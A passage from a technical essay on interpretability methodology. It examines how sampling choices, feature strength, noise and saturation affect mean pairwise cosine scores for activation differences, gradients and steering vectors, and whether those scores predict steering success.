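A mean pairwise cosine depends on which inputs a researcher samples. The two-ReLU feature, for example, scores 1 or 0.648 depending on which quadrants the inputs cover. Sampling too few inputs biases some scores and makes the average direction unreliable. Even a large sample can miss a second direction if it contains only one kind of input.

### Bias in small samples

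Comparing each direction with an average that includes it inflates the score. For $n$ random directions, the score is about $1/\sqrt n$, while a leave-one-out score is about 0. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) notes the same bias in brain scans, where comparing each of 61 participants with a group mean that includes that participant gives 0.128 for pure noise.

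If the directions share a component, the two scores approach the same value, one from above and the other from below. The table shows the case where every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.1.

| Number of inputs | Cosine with the average of all | Cosine with the average of the others | Mean pairwise cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
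| 250 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

With 250 inputs the choice hardly matters, but with 10 inputs one score is twice the other.

Leftover noise also makes the average vector too long in small samples. This may be why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the raw differences between positive and negative examples shrank as the sample grew, while steering improved.

### How quickly the average direction settles

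*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how many pairs a steering vector needs. For each of 36 datasets, it averaged 500 activation differences, one from each pair, into a reference vector. It then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 differences, and computed the cosine between each subset's average and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, so the thesis treats about 150 pairs as sufficient for most behaviours.

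These cosines overstate the reliability, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If the differences have equal lengths and a mean pairwise cosine of $c$, the cosine between a subset of $m$ pairs and the reference is about

$$\frac{R_{500}}{R_m}, \qquad R_n = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}.$$

If the directions were random ($c = 0$), a subset of 150 pairs would still reach 0.55. A value of 0.95 corresponds to $c \approx 0.04$, and two separate sets of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of only 0.86.

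Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the agreement between two separate halves of a sample when the direction is the difference between two class averages. Let $n$ be the number of activations per class, $d$ the number of coordinates, and $\rho$ the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a coordinate within a class. Then

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

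This is the split-half formula from the previous section in different notation. Varshney tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Agreement between the two halves ranged from 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer, and the formula was accurate to within 0.0008. The measured values of $\rho$ imply a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26 to 0.55 between randomly paired differences, which is why the estimate of this direction stabilizes with so few prompts.

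Varshney tested whether a direction survives quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. An earlier paper had reported a cosine of 0.996 between the directions before and after quantization, but not the number of prompts. Without that number, readers can't tell whether 0.996 is higher than the cosine between directions from two samples of prompts in one unchanged model. In Varshney's four-bit test, the cosine between the original and quantized directions was 0.965, while directions from random halves of the prompts within the four-bit model had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The gap is evidence that quantization changed the direction, even though 0.965 looks high.

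Comparisons between kinds of input need the same split-half check. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial image vectors of two models. With a split-half cosine of 0.45, the full-sample vector would have a cosine of about 0.79 with the direction that unlimited data would give. A low cosine between such an image vector and a text vector would therefore be partly due to noise.

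Collecting more random examples to contrast with examples of a concept removes only part of the uncertainty in the concept vector. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that the vector's variance falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their result holds the concept examples fixed, and a concept in one widely used image collection has only about 50. They also cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept, estimated from different collections, could have a low cosine similarity.

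Fast convergence doesn't show that the direction is the right one. In the steering thesis, ten pairs were enough to exceed 0.95 for most datasets when the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and left the answer blank. But the same change of wording in every pair would speed up convergence just as a clear concept would.

### Top inputs, one format or everything

Sampling only the inputs that most activate a feature shows its direction when it is strongest, which may not be its typical direction. In a single illustrative case, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated images that activate one feature of a vision model to different degrees. At lower levels the images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, and at higher levels they showed a tennis ball. A researcher who looked only at the top images would call it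 a ball feature and miss the courts. *Don't trust your eyes* adds that someone could deliberately build a network in which the natural images that most activate a unit differ from what it usually responds to.

Testing with one prompt format shows only whether the direction stays the same when the content changes and the wording doesn't, so it can miss large failures on other wordings. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms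 well.

The explanation involves two directions, one that separates true from false in the same way for both forms and one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction took over. Suppose the shift from false to true is $g+p$ for affirmative statements and $g-p$ for negated ones, where $g$ and $p$ are perpendicular and their squared lengths are in these proportions. The cosine between the two shifts is

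$$\frac{|g|^2-|p|^2}{|g|^2+|p|^2},$$

which is −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. A sample of affirmative statements would give no hint of this, because all of its differences contain the same $g+p$.

Directions also differ between datasets. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a language model had answered correctly. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a cosine above 0.7 with each other. The title's "orthogonal" is too strong for a cosine just below 0.5, because two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.017. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports directions closer to orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.154 between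 datasets, although the directions within one dataset were largely shared.

Sampling from the full distribution answers how well one direction will do on average in actual use. The result depends on the mixture. If a share $p$ of the inputs comes from group A and the rest from group B, the overall mean pairwise cosine for a large sample is

$$c = p^2c_A + (1-p)^2c_B + 2p(1-p)\,c_{AB}.$$

If the score averages 0.6 for pairs of inputs from the same group and 0.1 for pairs from different groups, a sample split evenly between groups A and B scores 0.35, and a sample with 90% of its inputs from group A scores 0.51. The second sample looks more consistent only because it contains few inputs from group B. For steering, the inputs that matter may be the texts to be changed, which is a reason to use neutral contexts, as Shafran and Geva did.

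Inputs that share a source can also distort the score. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model, from 800 recordings per emotion. The recordings came from only ten speakers, so treating them as independent inputs would have hidden the speakers' effect on the results. When Kuli built the directions from separate halves of the speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions disappeared. The direction for anger then had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the two halves and 0.60 with the direction for surprise, so there is little evidence that these two emotions have distinct directions.

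### Directions across regimes in 46 vision models

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether a concept keeps its direction across visually unrelated images. They used 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into an activation vector. Some, such as CLIP and SigLIP, were trained to match images with captions, some on images alone, and some with category labels.

The study covers one change in each of ten concept families. For the change from 2 to 3, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. For the change from clean to dirty, they were carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. Ageing had two regimes, faces and hands. The change from dog to horse had four regimes that differed in style, such as photographs and sketches.

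For each model and concept, they computed direction consistency within each regime and from each regime (the source) to every other regime (the target). The baseline kept the source direction but replaced the target's matched pairs with random pairs from all images for that concept. They used a one-sided Welch t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, to test whether the real score was higher than the baseline. With $m$ regimes there are $m^2$ tests, so they required $p < 0.05/m^2$, a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.

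The fragmentation score is the share of the $m(m-1)$ cross-regime tests that fail. A score of 0 means every regime's direction beats the baseline in every other regime, and a score of 1 means no regime's direction beats it in any other regime.

Within regimes, 99.1% of 2,530 tests beat the baseline. Across regimes, 52.2% of 13,984 did. The rates varied widely between concepts:

| Change | Images per regime and value | Cross-regime tests passed | Correlation of local and global scores ($\tau$) |
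|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | about 151 | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 74 | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy to sunny | 30 | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 30 | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright to dark | 30 | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 30 | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean to dirty | 30 | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 30 | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 30 | 18.3% | 0.52 |

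Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that dogs, horses and old age have visual cues, such as shape or wrinkles, that carry over between regimes, whereas a number has no common appearance. In one supervised vision transformer, the change from 2 to 3 scored 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes but failed 8 of the 12 cross-regime tests, giving a fragmentation score of 0.67. A CLIP model passed all 12, giving a fragmentation score of 0. For cleanliness, the fragmentation scores were 0.92 for the supervised model and 0.08 for the CLIP model.

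The last column of the table gives Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, between a model's average score within regimes (local linearity) and its average score across regimes (global linearity), computed over the 46 models. All ten values are positive, so models with more consistent directions within each regime also tend to share directions across regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other.

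The directions also served as probes. A direction from one regime was used to classify images from another, by which side of the second regime's mean they fell on. That mean came from only five images per class. Accuracy rose with global linearity ($\tau$ = 0.77 for numbers, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for sunniness).

### What the fragmentation score leaves out

The fragmentation score counts significant results but ignores their size. The supervised transformer had four significant cross-regime scores for numbers, all between 0.03 and 0.05. A masked autoencoder, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had only two, 0.30 and 0.34, both between dots and spheres. Its fragmentation score is 0.83, worse than the supervised model's 0.67, although it has by far the strongest link between two regimes.

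We can estimate how closely the source and target directions align from the published scores. Let $m'$ be the average of the unit difference vectors in the target regime, and $\theta$ the angle between $m'$ and the source direction. The cross-regime score is then $|m'|\cos\theta$. With enough images, the target's within-regime score is close to $|m'|$, so dividing the cross-regime score by the within-regime score gives approximately $\cos\theta$.

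For dots and spheres in a SigLIP model, this gives $0.54/0.77 = 0.70$ one way and $0.49/0.68 = 0.72$ the other. The two ratios should agree, since they estimate the same angle. For fingers and dots in the CLIP model, the ratios are 0.15 and 0.16, so the two average directions are about 81 degrees apart. The fragmentation score can therefore be 0 even when the average directions are nearly perpendicular.

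A test may fail only because there were too few images. Suppose the true cross-regime score is 0.05, the baseline is 0, the individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, and the groups are the same size. With four regimes, the test would miss this link about 80% of the time with 30 images and about 20% of the time with 100. With ten regimes, the threshold is stricter, and the test would miss the link more than 90% of the time with 30 images. So the same geometry looks more fragmented when the sample is smaller or the study has more regimes.

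This matters for comparing concepts, because dog to horse had the most images and young to old had the fewest regimes. It can't explain all the differences, since foggy to sunny passed far more tests than 2 to 3 despite having less than a third as many images. The overall figure of 52.2% also gives more weight to concepts with many regimes, because ten regimes contribute 90 ordered pairs per model and two contribute only 2. When the ten concepts are weighted equally, the average is 67%.

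Other problems make the tests too lenient. All the cosines between two regimes use the same estimated source direction, so an error in that direction shifts them together. The t-test treats them as independent, so it tests only whether this particular estimate fits the target and doesn't account for how the estimate would change with new source images. Within a regime, the leave-one-out averages are computed from almost the same differences, so those cosines aren't independent either.

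The baseline also omits the matching by distance, and matching alone can raise a within-regime score. Suppose two groups of 30 images come from the same distribution, so no concept separates them. If matching halves the mean squared length of the differences, the mean pairwise cosine rises from 0 to about $1/29$, and direction consistency rises to about 0.13. The supervised transformer scored 0.20 for clean and dirty carpets, with 30 images of each, so comparing that score with a baseline near 0 makes it look like stronger evidence of a shared direction than it is. Most published within-regime scores are well above 0.3, and matching is unlikely to explain those.

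Across regimes, matching doesn't raise the expected score when there is no shared direction. But it narrows the spread of the individual cosines without making their average more certain, so the t-test gives p-values that are too small. This and the lack of images bias the 52.2% figure in opposite ways, so it is unclear whether the figure is too high or too low.

The correlation between local and global linearity also follows partly from how the scores are defined. Since the cross-regime score is $|m'|\cos\theta$, a model with less noise within regimes scores higher on both, even if the angles between regimes stay the same. But those angles do seem to be smaller in at least one comparison. For numbers, the SigLIP model's within-regime scores are on average 13% higher than the CLIP model's, while its cross-regime scores are 60% higher. The probe results are also reassuring, because they use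 no matched pairs in the target regime, and matching doesn't change the average difference in the source regime.

### A sampling protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Before computing any directions, write down which inputs the claim covers and divide them into regimes, such as prompt formats, datasets or kinds of image. Include negated statements if the concept is truth.
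2. Sample independent sources, such as speakers or documents, and take the same number from each regime. If you sample by activation level, include weak and moderate activations and report them separately from the top inputs.
3. Estimate $c$ within each regime from a pilot sample, then choose the sample size. For two separate averages of $m$ inputs each to have an expected cosine of $r$, you need about
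$$m = \frac{r(1-c)}{c(1-r)}.$$
For $r = 0.95$, this is 44 inputs if $c = 0.3$ and 456 if $c = 0.04$.
4. Compute the mean pairwise cosine within each regime and between each pair of regimes. Divide each between-regime value by the square root of the product of the two within-regime values, which estimates the cosine between the regimes' average directions.
5. For activation differences, build the baseline by shuffling the labels within each regime and repeating every later step, including any matching. For gradients, use unrelated features at the same layer.
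6. To get an interval for each value, resample whole sources in both regimes and repeat the matching and averaging each time.
7. Report the values and intervals instead of only counting significant results. If an interval includes both 0 and a value large enough to matter, describe the link as undetermined. To compute an overall score, weight the regimes by how often they occur in the intended use, and state the weights.

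## How the strength of a feature changes the score

A sample that covers every regime can still give a misleading score, because a feature's directions can agree when the feature is strong but vary widely when it is weak. "Strong" can refer to the size of a property's contribution to the activation, the value of $f(h)$ on an input, or how far an experimenter moves the activation. Each affects the score differently.

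### A short trace among noise

Suppose a property shifts every activation by the same vector $sa$, where $a$ has unit length and the number $s$ is the length of the trace. Each measured difference also contains whatever else differs between the two inputs. Call this the noise $e_i$, and suppose it has length $\sigma$ and an independent random direction for each pair:

$$v_i = s\,a + e_i.$$

In many dimensions, the noise adds almost nothing to the dot product of two differences, which is about $s^2$. As in the earlier model of pairs that differ in more than one property, the mean pairwise cosine is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length:

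$$c \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The score is 0.1 if the trace is a third as long as the noise, 0.5 if they are equally long, and 0.9 if the trace is three times as long. The property acts along exactly one direction in all three cases, so a low score may mean only that the trace is short compared with the noise.

To correct for this, let the direction vary too. Replace $a$ with a unit vector $a_i$ for each input, and let $k$ be the mean cosine between these noiseless directions. The average dot product becomes $s^2k$, so

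$$c \approx k\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad k \approx c\,\frac{s^2+\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

Measuring each input twice can give an estimate of the fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. For the property "French", we can paraphrase a contract, translate both versions and take the difference between each version and its translation. If the two differences share the direction $a_i$ but have independent noise, the cosine between them estimates the fraction. Suppose this cosine is 0.10. If differences from unrelated texts also have a mean cosine of 0.10, then $k = 1$ and the direction is constant. If their mean cosine is 0.05, then $k = 0.5$ and the direction varies. Anything else the paraphrases share, such as a change in length from translating contracts, counts as part of the trace and makes $k$ too low.

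Another way to estimate $\sigma^2$ is to collect control pairs, in which both inputs lack the property but differ as much as the real pairs do in other respects, and take the mean squared length of their differences. For short traces, a small error in this estimate can change the corrected score a lot. Suppose the real differences have a mean squared length of 10, the control differences have one of 9, and the score is 0.05. Then $k = 0.05\times10/(10-9) = 0.5$. If the control value were 9.45, which is 5% higher, $k$ would be 0.91. A corrected score therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in $\sigma^2$.

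This correction is for activation differences. An exact gradient has no measurement noise, so if a feature's gradients at two inputs point in different directions, the direction in which the feature rises fastest really differs between them.

### The lengths of activation differences

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports the lengths of 500 differences in each of its 36 behaviour datasets. Within every dataset, the lengths formed a single, roughly symmetric peak with a slight tail towards long differences. The spread relative to each dataset's mean length looked much the same across datasets. The datasets therefore don't contain separate groups of short and long differences, and a few very long differences are unlikely to determine the steering vectors.

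The thesis also divided each length by the length of the dataset's steering vector. The mean ratio is at least 1, because an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. It was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all differences in a dataset have the same length, the ratio is $1/R$, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to $R = 0.5$ and a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.25, and a ratio of 4 to a cosine of about 0.06. In the model above, the trace would be about 0.58 times as long as the noise for the easiest behaviours and at most about 0.26 times for the hardest.

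The thesis concludes that the directions vary too much in the hard datasets for one vector to represent the behaviour. But a short trace with a constant direction would give the same ratios. It would also fit the thesis's observation that the differences were longer on average in the datasets that were easier to steer. With noise of fixed length, a trace of $0.58\sigma$ makes the differences 12% longer than a trace of $0.26\sigma$. Measuring the same questions repeatedly could show which explanation is right, but the answer letters would have to be balanced, since the change of letter is part of each difference and isn't random noise.

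### A gradient that turns as the feature rises

The value of a feature on an input can affect the direction itself. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors and let

$$f(h) = a\cdot h + 0.1\,(b\cdot h)^2, \qquad \nabla f(h) = a + 0.2\,(b\cdot h)\,b.$$

The cosine between the gradient and $a$ is $1/\sqrt{1+0.04\,(b\cdot h)^2}$. The table shows how it falls as the activation moves along $b$, with $a\cdot h$ held at 0.

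| $b\cdot h$ | $f(h)$ | Gradient | Cosine with $a$ | Angle from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $a$ | 1 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.1 | $a+0.2b$ | 0.98 | 11° |
| 5 | 2.5 | $a+b$ | 0.71 | 45° |
| 10 | 10 | $a+2b$ | 0.45 | 63° |

Whether this feature acts along one direction depends on the data. If $b\cdot h$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, almost every gradient lies close to $a$. If the standard deviation is 10, the gradient lies more than 45 degrees from $a$ on 62% of inputs.

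The score on strong inputs depends on which ones are sampled. If $b\cdot h = 10$ on all of them, every gradient is $a+2b$ and the score is 1, but this shared direction is 63 degrees from the gradient direction on weak inputs. If $b\cdot h$ is 10 on half the inputs and −10 on the other half, gradients from opposite halves have a cosine of −0.6 and the score is 0.2. The value of $f$ doesn't determine the gradient either, because $f$ is also 10 where $a\cdot h = 10$ and $b\cdot h = 0$, and the gradient there is $a$.

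### Inputs with no gradient, or almost none

An autoencoder feature can be inactive on almost every input, and it has no gradient to score where it is inactive. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that responds to Arabic script, found by training autoencoders on a one-layer language model. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the feature was active on at most 0.16% of all tokens. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 16 usable gradients at most, so one has to search for active inputs.

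Some of the discarded inactive inputs do contain the concept. The Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where another Arabic feature fired instead. When a character was split into several tokens, the feature usually fired only on the last. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features that had clear explanations, with interpretability scores above 0.9, but never fired on new passages generated to activate them. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the passages began immediately with the relevant text. A gradient score should therefore come with its coverage, meaning what share of the inputs containing the concept have a nonzero gradient. A score of 0.95 with 20% coverage is based on only a fifth of the inputs that contain the concept.

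Saturation causes a different problem. A sigmoid probe is nearly flat once it is confident, so its gradient is tiny on the inputs that show the concept most clearly. Scaling a tiny vector to unit length magnifies any error in it. *Right Makes Might* (2026) uses the relevant derivative in a method for training language models. For a vector $v$ with unit direction $u = v/|v|$,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{|v|}\big(I - uu^\top\big).$$

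The bracket removes the part of a change that lies along $v$, since that part affects only the length. Because of the factor in front, the same small sideways error turns a vector half as long twice as far.

The gradient of a probe $\sigma(a\cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $a$ has unit length, has length 0.25 at $a\cdot h = 0$ and about 0.000045 at $a\cdot h = 10$. An error of 0.00001 perpendicular to the gradient turns the longer one by about 0.002 degrees and the shorter one by 12 degrees. At $a\cdot h = 15$, the error is over 30 times as long as the gradient, so it almost entirely determines the measured direction. With 32-bit numbers, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 when $a\cdot h$ is a little above 17. The usual formula $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ then gives a gradient of zero, and the inputs where the feature is strongest drop out of the sample as if it were inactive.

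If a feature is a sigmoid, $f(h) = \sigma(g(h))$, its gradient is $\sigma'(g(h))\,\nabla g(h)$, which has the same direction as $\nabla g(h)$. We can therefore differentiate $g$ instead and avoid computing the tiny factor $\sigma'(g(h))$. Similarly, for any probability $p$, including that of an output token, we can differentiate the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient is parallel to that of $p$.

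Other saturated functions may need a minimum gradient length. Researchers can choose one by recomputing some gradients at higher numerical precision and finding the length below which their directions change noticeably. They should then report how many inputs the minimum removes and the score with and without those inputs.

### Weak activations are less specific

Inputs on which a dictionary feature is barely active may not contain its concept at all. Bricken and colleagues measured this for the Arabic feature by estimating how much more likely each piece of text was under a model of Arabic script than under the training data as a whole. Only 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active were Arabic, compared with 98% of those with an activation above 5. Similarly, all ten random examples on which their DNA feature had an activation above 6 were DNA, while many weaker ones failed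 the automatic test for it. That test missed real DNA written with spaces or punctuation, so it undercounts the DNA among the weaker examples.

These were hand-picked features in a very small model, but later work found the same decline in a large one. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The strong activations all fitted the proposed explanations well, and the fit grew worse as activation fell. Weak activations were often still related to the concept. For instance, a feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to instructions for passing something through particular holes in a mechanical part.

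Unrelated inputs can lower a score sharply, because a pair of inputs adds to the score only if both contain the concept. Suppose the activation differences from inputs that contain the concept have a mean cosine of 0.8, and all other pairs average 0. If 98% of the inputs contain the concept, the score is $0.98^2\times0.8 = 0.77$. If only 25% do, it is 0.05. Unrelated inputs affect scores for activation differences, output effects and gradients at earlier layers, but not for the fixed gradient at the autoencoder's own layer.

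There is reason not to ignore weak activations altogether. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature from the model, it predicted Arabic text less well where the feature had been highly active and, to a lesser degree, where it had been about half as active. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point, and its matching Arabic feature was more specific than the first model's at activations between 0 and 1. The specificity of weak activations can therefore depend on the training run as well as the concept.

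### Scoring by activation band

A single score over all active inputs mixes these effects. A better method is to divide the inputs into bands by activation, sample the same number from each, and compute the score within each band and between bands. Weak activations usually outnumber strong ones, so a random sample of active inputs would provide little information about the strong ones.

The activation bands should be relative to each feature, such as fifths of the range from zero to a high percentile of its activations. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) uses fixed thresholds, which illustrate the difficulty. It keeps only texts on which a feature's activation exceeds the threshold, and only features with at least four such texts, so a higher threshold gives better examples but fewer features. At a threshold of 15, one type of autoencoder kept over 3,000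 interpretable features and two others just over 1,000. Part of this gap may come from differences in scale, since doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

The score for activation differences usually rises from weak bands to strong ones, even if the direction never changes. The trace of an autoencoder feature grows in proportion to its activation, so if the noise is constant, a ninefold increase in activation can raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9. To test whether the direction has changed, one can divide the mean cosine between two bands by the square root of the product of their within-band scores, as in the earlier comparison of regimes. The table gives the results for the noise model and the quadratic feature.

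| Case | Within weak band | Within strong band | Between bands | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant direction, trace $\sigma/3$ or $3\sigma$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Quadratic feature, $b\cdot h = 1$ or $10$ | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Using the within-band scores alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about both features. The feature with a constant direction looks inconsistent in its weak band, and the quadratic feature looks perfectly consistent in both bands, although its gradient turns by 52 degrees between them.

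Choosing inputs by the feature's own activation also creates some agreement. If activations are pure noise in 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, those more than 3 units along some direction $e$ average about 3.3 units along it. Their mean pairwise cosine is therefore about 0.18, even though there is no feature. In 4,096 equally noisy dimensions the cosine would be only 0.003, but real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions. A suitable baseline is the score for the top inputs along a random direction, selected in the same way.

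### How far a local direction reaches

A gradient describes the effect of small steps, but steering often uses large ones. At an activation with $b\cdot h = 0$, the quadratic feature has gradient $a$, so a small step along $b$ has almost no effect. A step of length 1 raises the feature by 0.1 along $b$ and by 1 along $a$. At length 10, both steps raise it by 10. At length 20, the step along $b$ raises it by 40, twice as much as the step along $a$. Gradients at the starting points could therefore agree perfectly without showing the effect of large steps along $b$.

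Shafran and Geva tested how well local derivatives predict the effects of larger pushes on a language model's output. They measured the effect by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A push $\alpha v$ changes the logits by $\alpha Jv$, with an error that grows as $\alpha^2$. For a small logit change $x$, the KL divergence is $\frac12x^\top Fx$, with an error that grows as the cube of $x$. Substituting one into the other gives

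$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\alpha v}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^\top S v + O(\alpha^3), \qquad S = J^\top F J,$$

where $v^\top Sv$ is the squared capacity from their decomposition. The error is one power of $\alpha$ higher than the prediction. If a prediction is 1% off at a strength of 1, one should expect it to be about 10% off at a strength of 10, as long as the cubic term dominates the error.

They compared this prediction with the observed change for 64 random unit directions at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, using neutral texts and four models. They report close agreement, with similar results across layers and for effects up to 16 tokens later, but don't give a strength at which the agreement ends. The predicted divergence grows about 180,000-fold over this range, so a prediction can follow the general trend and still be wrong by a factor of two or more at the largest strengths.

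The agreement must also end once $\alpha$ is large enough. These models normalise the activation before later layers use it, so when the push is much longer than the original activation, those layers receive little except the direction $v$. Increasing $\alpha$ further then hardly changes the output, but the predicted divergence keeps growing as $\alpha^2$.

Steering vectors probably reach the limit at a lower strength than random directions. Shafran and Geva found that their steering vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions of the same length. At the same strength, the predicted divergence is therefore about 3.6 times as large along a steering vector, and a strength of 67 along a steering vector corresponds to 128 along a random direction.

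In a second experiment, Shafran and Geva applied 11 strengths from 0.4 to 100 and had another language model rate the fluency of the resulting text from 0 to 1. While fluency stayed at 0.8 or more, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had already been among the most likely 2.5%. The model's behaviour changed in kind, with substantial probability moving to other tokens, only at strengths of 10 and above, where fluency fell below 0.6. This change was clearest in Llama and Mistral. Gemma and Qwen mostly kept to the original tokens even at high strengths, so 10 is not a general limit. Activations differ in length between models and layers, so giving a push as a fraction of the typical activation length is more informative.

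The gradient of a probability can also give a poor prediction of how that probability changes, even at strengths where the logits still respond linearly. Suppose a concept's tokens have a total probability of 0.001, and a push raises all their logits by 5 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The local derivative predicts an increase in probability of 0.005, but the actual increase is 0.128, about 26 times as much. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by exactly 5, as their derivative predicts. For large pushes, predicting the change in log-odds and then converting to probabilities is therefore safer.

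If a gradient is to guide an intervention, one can check it at the intended strength. For any differentiable feature,

$$f(h+\alpha v) - f(h) = \alpha\int_0^1 \nabla f(h+t\alpha v)\cdot v\;dt,$$

so the exact effect depends on the average gradient along the path of the push, not only on the gradient at its start. One can compute the gradient at several points on each path and take its cosine with the starting gradient. If these cosines stay high and the lengths barely change, the local direction remains a good guide. Otherwise one should push each input by the full amount, record the change in the output, and compute the mean pairwise cosine of those changes separately for each strength.

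## Whether the score predicts successful steering

The usual steering method, described in the first section, is contrastive activation addition. It averages the differences $v_i$ from $n$ training pairs to get $\bar v$, then adds a multiple $\lambda\bar v$ to the activation of each new input.

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in 2024, building on a method that used the difference in activations between a single pair of texts. The 2024 method adds the same vector to the activations for every input, so it should work best if all inputs need the same change.

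The mean pairwise cosine $c$ makes this more precise. Suppose that $v_i$ is exactly the shift that input $i$ needs in order to show the behaviour, and that all the differences have length $\ell$. With $\lambda = 1$, steering moves input $i$ a fraction $\bar v\cdot v_i/\ell^2$ of the way along its own difference. The average of this fraction is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\bar v\cdot v_i}{\ell^2} = \frac{|\bar v|^2}{\ell^2} = R^2 \approx c.$$

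At a score of 0.25, the steering vector supplies a quarter of the needed shift on average, and at 0.06 it supplies about a sixteenth. Steering shifts an input in the wrong direction if the input's own difference has a negative cosine with $\bar v$. Low scores should therefore coincide with small effects and frequent reversals.

But if the differences point in different directions only because of noise, averaging them removes the noise, and steering could work well despite a low score. How well the score predicts steering is therefore also evidence about why their directions vary.

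### Steering that reverses

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that average results had hidden how much steering varies between inputs. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and measured how steeply this difference rose as $\lambda$ went from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets the slope was negative for almost half the questions, which means the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on those questions.

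Part of the variation came from the previously mentioned preference for particular answer tokens. The models were easier to steer towards B in a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals and towards A in one about self-awareness. In other datasets, the answer format explained little of the variation.

Tan and colleagues found that largely the same datasets were easy or hard to steer in both models, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They suggested that the unsteerable datasets might be too small or of low quality, that the models might not represent those behaviours linearly, or that one label might cover several separate behaviours. Each of the last two explanations should lower the agreement among the activation differences, so measuring that agreement is a way to check them.

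### Agreement across 36 behaviours

Braun and colleagues made this check on their 36 behaviour datasets, which come from the same collection. They tested each steering vector on 500 new questions, mostly with $\lambda = 1$. Vectors from all seven prompt types raised the logit difference on average. But the logit difference fell on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. (A fall need not change the model's answer, because it may be small or start from a large lead.)

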